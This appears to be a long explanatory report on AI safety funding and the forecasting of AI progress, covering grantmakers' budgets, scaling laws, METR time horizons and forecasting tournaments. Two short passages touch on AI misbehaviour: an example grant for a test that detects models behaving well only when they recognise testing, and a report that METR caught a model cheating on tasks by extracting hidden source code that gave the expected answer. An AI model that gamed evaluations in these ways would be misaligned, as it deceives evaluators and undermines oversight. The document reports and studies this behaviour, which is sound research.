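# How predictable AI development is, and whether safety funding helps or backfires

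## What does funding AI safety assume about the future?

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. These harms include people using AI to build weapons or attack computer networks, and AI systems pursuing goals nobody wanted them to have. Some people in the field test models for dangerous abilities before release, and some look for training methods that make models do what their developers intend. Others draft laws or teach newcomers. Safety funding is the money that foundations, governments and companies spend on this work.

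Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Some of the harm these grants address is already visible, but the worst losses that funders fear would come from systems that do not exist yet. Funding work to prevent those losses therefore involves guessing what the systems will be like and when they will arrive.

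### The chain behind a grant

Suppose that in late 2026 a foundation gives a laboratory $5 million over two years to build a test that detects whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The foundation is predicting that within a few years companies will release models that can tell a test from real use and can do great damage. It has also chosen to fund this test rather than better containment or a campaign for a law on releases. The laboratory then has to build a test that works on models that didn't exist when it wrote the proposal. For the test to lower the risk, a developer must run it, believe a bad result and hold the model back.

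The forecast may be wrong. The dangerous models might arrive in eighteen months, before the test is ready, or work so differently that the test measures nothing useful. Most of the money would then be wasted, though the researchers would keep their training.

Even if the forecast is right, the grant may do harm. Suppose the models arrive on schedule, the test works as designed, and one model passes. Its developer might treat the pass as permission to release something it would otherwise have kept back for a year. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) list four ways that work on alignment, by which they mean getting AI systems to act as developers intend, could do harm. It may advance capabilities (what AI systems can do) more than safeguards, create a false sense of security, make a system safe enough to tempt its developer to use it but not safe enough for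 everyone else, or make a system obedient to someone with bad aims. They are confident that funders can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. They also note that public money may change very little if it pays for work that companies would have done anyway.

A little arithmetic shows why the two failures need separate treatment. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, *a* the reduction in risk if it is right, and *b* the reduction if it is wrong. The expected reduction is

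*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose *b* is zero, so a grant aimed at the wrong future does nothing. If *a* is 2 units and *p* is 0.7, the grant is worth 1.4 units. A funder who forecasts better and picks a target with *p* at 0.9 gets 1.8 units. But if the work raises risk when it succeeds, so that *a* is −1, the same improvement in forecasting changes the result from −0.7 to −0.9. Better forecasting makes a harmful grant worse because the money is more likely to go where it has an effect.

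The two failures are independent in that either can happen without the other, but a forecast can also influence how carefully people check for harm. Coefficient Giving says it moves quickly partly because transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did) may arrive within a few years. It has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This may not lower the quality of its grants, especially those that are plainly good, but it leaves less time to notice that a project could do harm.

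Another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, added an outside panel in 2026 as a check on grants whose good and bad effects were still disputed. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the public grantmaking platform Manifund, the panel's members were to review 30 to 35 proposals and advise SFF, but could not veto any. SFF recommended 115 grants in its main round that year, so the number of disputed proposals was substantial.

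### Who pays, and how much

Most of the identifiable money comes from foundations, and most of that comes from very few people. Manifund's table of thirteen grantmakers totals about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of SFF's 2026 round. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic come next among the older private grantmakers. Astralis, a newer fund, pools donations for work in Europe and Asia and takes no money from the major AI companies. Because funding is so concentrated, a change in one funder's view of the future can redirect a large part of the field.

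These totals are less reliable than they appear. The table's figure of $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers a narrower portfolio. Some money is counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. The 2026 figures are plans and estimates. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, is listed at $250 million but had not published a list of the grants behind that figure by 1 November. Without those two rows, the 2026 total falls to about $1.4 billion. A fair estimate is roughly half a billion dollars in 2025 and between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion in 2026.

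Among governments, Britain offers the clearest figures. DSIT, its science and technology department, set aside £66 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced another £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without stating over how many years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to about $161 million.

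AI companies fund safety work in several ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropies in supporting an outside research fund of just over $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. The companies' largest contribution is probably the salaries and computing of their own safety teams, but there is no good total for these. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate from staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked negligible beside spending on more powerful systems. However, counting job titles misses engineers who work on both safety and capabilities.

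Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Those figures imply running costs of about $12.6 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure alone at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026.

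| Spending | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen safety grantmakers (Manifund) | $566m | $1.85bn expected | Grants, with some double counting; many 2026 rows are estimates |
| Largest single funder (Coefficient Giving) | $351m | over $1bn expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| UK AI Security Institute (DSIT) | £66m | £60m | Planned budget by financial year, before the extra £120m |
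| Anthropic, all running costs (Business Today) | about $12.6bn | no full-year figure | Revenue plus operating loss |
| Anthropic, computing only (The Indian Express) | $2.33bn in the first half | $8.95bn in the first half | Development of models and service to customers |

So Anthropic spent almost five times as much on computing in six months as thirteen grantmakers expect to give away in the whole year. Anthropic's costs include its own safety research and answering customers' requests, so this figure doesn't compare spending on safety with spending on capabilities. Using the big technology firms' building programmes instead would overstate the gap, because the leading AI developers together probably use under half of the world's AI computing power, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Counting only the final training run of each model would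 understate it, because Epoch AI found that such runs made up a small share of research computing at all three companies it examined. The outside funders are small on any of these measures, and they depend on choosing targets that the companies neglect.

### How far ahead each kind of work must look

Funders take time to choose whom to fund before any work starts. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute twelve days after the first conversation, and it presents this as an example of its new speed. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, closed a call for proposals on trustworthy AI in May 2026. It had planned to decide in the summer but had named no winners by November.

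A technical project then commonly runs for one to two years. Schmidt's joint call on the safety of interacting AI systems and the policy call in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* both offered grants of that length, the latter at $200,000 to $2 million a year. Bigger awards can last longer. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three. Someone who approves such a grant at the end of 2026 needs some idea of what AI will be like in 2028 or 2029.

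Doctoral programmes take much longer to produce results. A doctorate usually takes three to four years in Britain and often five or more in the United States, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 will finish between about 2030 and 2033, and most of the benefit comes from the career that follows. A funder who expects human-level AI (AI that matches people at nearly all tasks) by 2030 has little reason to pay for this, unless the students contribute while they study. Retraining people who already have a profession is quicker. In May 2026, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began offering grants of up to $200,000 to people who move into safety or biosecurity work full-time.

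A government can open a testing institute quickly if it wants to. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, in November 2023, building on a taskforce from earlier that year. *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, a March 2024 announcement, included an update on the institute's progress towards testing the most advanced systems, and the institute published its first results in May. Its budget, however, follows a four-year plan that runs to 2030, and the Treasury added the £120 million before the first year was over.

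Laws are slower, and AI can change while legislators are still working on them. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not specifically covered. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages over the following years. On the same timetable, a law proposed at the end of 2026 would enter into force in 2030.

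One response is to plan for several timelines. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. It also thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if the technology took much longer. If that is right, many of its grants depend less on the forecast than its sense of urgency suggests.

### What a forecast can be about

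"AI is moving fast" could refer to at least four things, and a grant may depend on only one of them.

Forecasters can use contracts to partly predict the inputs to AI, such as computing power, chips and money, because companies order much of this years in advance. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express, although some are conditional and the final bill may be lower.

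Benchmark scores measure how AI systems do on a fixed set of tasks. They are convenient to forecast because anyone can look up the result. But a high score on programming problems is not enough to predict what will happen when a company gives the system to ten thousand employees, or when a criminal gets hold of it.

AI's effects on society, such as changes in employment, crime and public health, depend on buyers, regulators and attackers as much as on the models. Britain's new £165 million biosecurity initiative is based partly on an expectation that AI will add to biological threats. In the same package, HM Treasury gave £23 million over three years to an institute that studies AI's economic effects, to reduce uncertainty about such effects.

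The arrival of human-level AI is the hardest of the four to pin down, because people disagree about what would count. Some would count a system that could do nearly all office work but couldn't repair a boiler, and others wouldn't. Two forecasters can give dates decades apart mainly because they define human-level AI differently.

Evidence about AI's performance or adoption is easily mistaken for evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving attributes a shift towards earlier dates for transformative AI to rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of leading companies, and personal experience of using the tools. All of these are evidence about performance or adoption. Inferring a date from them takes a further argument, which may be a good one, but a funder should know when a grant depends on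 it. A fellowship for students who will graduate in 2032 depends on it heavily, while a project to test next year's models for hacking skills hardly does.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often give probabilities, and a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. Even if a 70% forecast is right, the event will fail to happen three times in ten. Observers can instead check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

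The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

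Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose events of some type happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% will average a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of a hundred events happen, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Someone who gives 90% to fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the rest, of which 5 happen, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09. A funder needs the second kind of forecaster, and also needs to know which mistakes matter most,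 because the Brier score weights errors about trivial and vital questions equally.

All of this requires many questions with known answers. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores provide them regularly, but human-level AI will arrive only once, if at all. Someone who gives it a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 will score 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't, but we can't judge from that one score whether 70% was a sensible estimate in 2026.

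## Which parts of AI progress follow a steady trend?

The most regular trend in AI is in how well language models predict text. Developers train these models by having them repeatedly guess the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of writing. For each guess, the model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better guesses. A model that typically gives the right token a 5% chance has a loss of about 3.

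### Predicting loss from small runs

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the computing power used in training, the amount of text and the size of the model. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, which for computing power is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵅ.

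Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power. *E* is a floor that more computing power cannot lower, since nobody could predict every word of a text. *A* and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate from training runs.

Suppose a developer does three small runs, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and gets losses of 3.70, 3.48 and 3.29. If the floor is 1.70, the losses exceed it by 2.00, 1.78 and 1.59. Each step multiplies this excess by about 0.891 (so α is 0.05). Two more steps, to a run a hundred times larger than the largest so far, should bring the excess to 1.26 and the loss to 2.96. The returns diminish quickly, though, since halving the excess at this rate takes about a million times the computing power.

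In practice the developer must also estimate the floor, which takes more than three runs, and must keep the training recipe consistent at every size. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

A longer version of the formula separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ.

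*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, an approximation that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) also uses. On a fixed computing budget, a developer who doubles *N* must halve *D*, and the formula helps find the mix of model size and training text with the lowest loss.

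The answer depends on how carefully researchers fit the data. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about threefold. The longer formula often fits significantly worse than other methods, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), and has little theory behind it.

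Researchers also don't agree on why the laws hold. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes one suggestion, that language has a power-law structure of its own and models pick it up. But in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, small models that learned to predict random walks through a random network had a loss that followed a power law, even though neither the walks nor the network had any such structure. Without an accepted explanation, it is hard to say how far beyond the existing data the trend will continue.

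Still, loss is steady enough to have attracted interest as a measure of progress. *AI #196*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity (loss on a different scale) had improved over time and suggested using perplexity to pace AI development.

### Why predicted loss does not give predicted skills

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Whether a model can find a flaw in a program may depend on a few tokens in a million, and a model can lower its average loss without improving on those. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also notes that models trained with the same computing power on different text can have different skills. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss corresponds to skill as long as the training text stays the same, even if the model's size and design change (summarised in *Small-Scale Experiments*,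 2026). This helps a company compare its own models, though it helps an outsider much less, because rival companies train on different text and rarely say what is in it.

Researchers have long disagreed about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, with no gradual improvement in between. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often caused the jump. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to answer a sum. With a 50% chance on each digit, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden jump when only complete answers are counted.

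*Small-Scale Experiments* says that a better choice of score removes some of the irregularity but not all of it, citing Du and colleagues (2024) and Zhao and colleagues (2026). Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below some threshold, even with gradual scoring. A jump that comes from the scoring may still matter. A ten-step attack on a computer network fails if any step fails, so a defender has good reason to count complete successes. The gradual score, if it is measured, is useful as an early warning.

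In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others it gets worse before it improves.

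More flexible methods make better predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Both errors are fairly small, which suggests that progress on a task can be roughly predictable even when it doesn't follow a simple formula. But the models tested were open-source, and a method that uses accuracy so far has little to learn from before an ability begins to appear.

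### The main trends up to late 2026

Apart from loss curves measured in the laboratory, the most persistent trend has been growth in the computing power used to train AI models. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that this computing power had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards for notable models. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that it was growing by a factor of four to five each year for leading models, or doubling every five to six months. Companies now rarely publish these figures, so estimates for the newest models are rougher.

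Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index to track what models can do. It assumes that each model has a level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and estimates the levels that best fit all the scores. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models have scores on overlapping benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

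The index began rising faster in 2024. The best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 afterwards, according to a summary of Epoch AI's data by the website Aigazine. In a later analysis, Epoch AI starts the trend line in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It puts the increase since then at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

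Anthropic may have sped up again. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounted for most of the speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

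That explanation is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. The released models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress rests on models Anthropic has not released.

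### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes. It may also fail at more than half of the work that takes people 12 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have checkable answers.

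On this measure, GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 could do tasks of about three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026 and recalculated the trend. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Progress looks faster in recent years, but the estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the line between them steeper.

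On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

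### How much the choice of slope matters

Suppose a funder wants to know when the horizon will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours in early February 2026, it must grow 13.3-fold, which takes 3.74 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon will reach 160 hours in 333 days, in January 2027. At 131 days per doubling it will take 490 days, until June 2027, and at 196 days it will take 733 days, until February 2028.

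The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The table repeats the calculation starting from each end of the interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 160 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
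|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.00 | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.74 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.28 | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

These dates are only illustrative, because METR calculated the doubling times before it corrected its estimates in March 2026. But they show that the starting point can matter as much as the slope. At 131 days per doubling, the dates in the top and bottom rows are 16 months apart.

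The November update allows a rough check of the three doubling times. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, so starting from 12 hours, they would give horizons of about 62, 36 and 25 hours by then. METR's figure of about a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the middle one. It also suggests that 66 hours was far too high for Opus 4.6, although the comparison is inexact because the task sets differ.

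### What breaks an extrapolation

A new training method can change the rate of progress with little warning. A forecast that extended the Epoch index from early 2024 at 8.1 points a year would have been about 14 points too low after two years, or roughly a year's progress at the new rate. Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the speedup. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and scaling laws for text prediction don't cover this stage of training.

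The same change could also be temporary. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), argues that developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small part of their computing budget. Once it becomes a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post expects slower progress in 2026 or 2027. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year, the rate the post gives for the fast period. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

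Benchmarks also run out of hard questions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software (Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). A better model could not score higher, so the benchmark can no longer measure how fast models improve. METR had a milder form of this problem in January, when its set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and METR had timed people on just five of them. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extended so far upwards.

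Horizon estimates also depend on whether cheating counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR warned that its horizon estimate depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. For example, a model might solve 8 of 20 long tasks honestly, cheat on 6 and fail the other 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the evaluator's choice alone can determine whether tasks of that length fall within the model's horizon.

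The testing setup can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that models must work out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning between moves. Both results are useful, but a trend line that mixed the two setups would show a jump even though the model hadn't changed.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of this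 easier range between 2023 and late 2024, which makes their progress in those years look more impressive than it was.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), added this uncertainty to METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people, however, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but at 131 days per doubling it would still move the date when the trend reaches 160 hours by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

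### From test tasks to real work

Most of these measures favour tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

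Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers research tasks that the company's staff gave to AI agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate was thus only 11 percentage points lower for tasks twice as long. The kind of work mattered more, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

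From these data, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks about 16 minutes long. Extrapolating from the Epoch index and METR's chart would give tasks 33 times as long. He concludes that such charts greatly exaggerate both what AI can do in real research and how fast it is improving.

He is probably right that nobody should apply METR's hours directly to a company's work, but the comparison overstates the gap in ability. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents came close to that rate on tasks of two to four hours. A working week is 10 to 20 times as long, so the difference in how people were timed could explain much of that gap.

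AI progress inside companies is harder to judge, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they delegate harder work each month, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

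## How accurate are forecasts one to three years ahead?

A trend line gives one forecast of where AI will be in a year or two, and people who know the field can try to improve on it. Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of this kind and later compared them with what happened. Most of their questions are about benchmark scores. Forecasters have often done worse on the few about revenue, biological risk and public opinion.

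### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held this tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and experts on threats such as AI and pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

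The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. The figures come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
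| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

The experts expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Climate technology may be part of the reason, because the experts expected faster change there too and were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected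 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so this doesn't show that a formula would have predicted the olympiad gold. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

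Participants had also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The institute found that these estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy on the short-run questions, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Knowing who best forecast MATH scores and hydrogen prices therefore barely helps a funder decide whether to believe the pessimists or the optimists about extinction. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

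Forecasts of AI progress were also too low outside this tournament. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest on benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the actual score on MATH was far into the upper tail of what participants thought possible. It reports that superforecasters from the prediction platform Hypermind missed by the most and were still too low in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead says that the experts underpredicted by more than the forecasters did. Because the two accounts conflict, the contest is better evidence that nearly everyone underestimated progress than evidence of which group did so most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes a mid-2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which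 machine learning experts thought it would take years for AI to write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios.

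The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are common in the AI safety community and much less common outside it, so the results show how well that community forecasts rather than how well AI researchers in general do.

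| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
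| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The last column comes from respondents who also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Somewhat more than a third of them did so properly. On average, 81% of these ranges contained the outcome on the five benchmarks, almost exactly the intended 80%, but only 58% did on revenue.

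Some of the benchmark forecasts look better than they were. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. The combined median happened to match the result. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score isn't strictly comparable with the first. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems.

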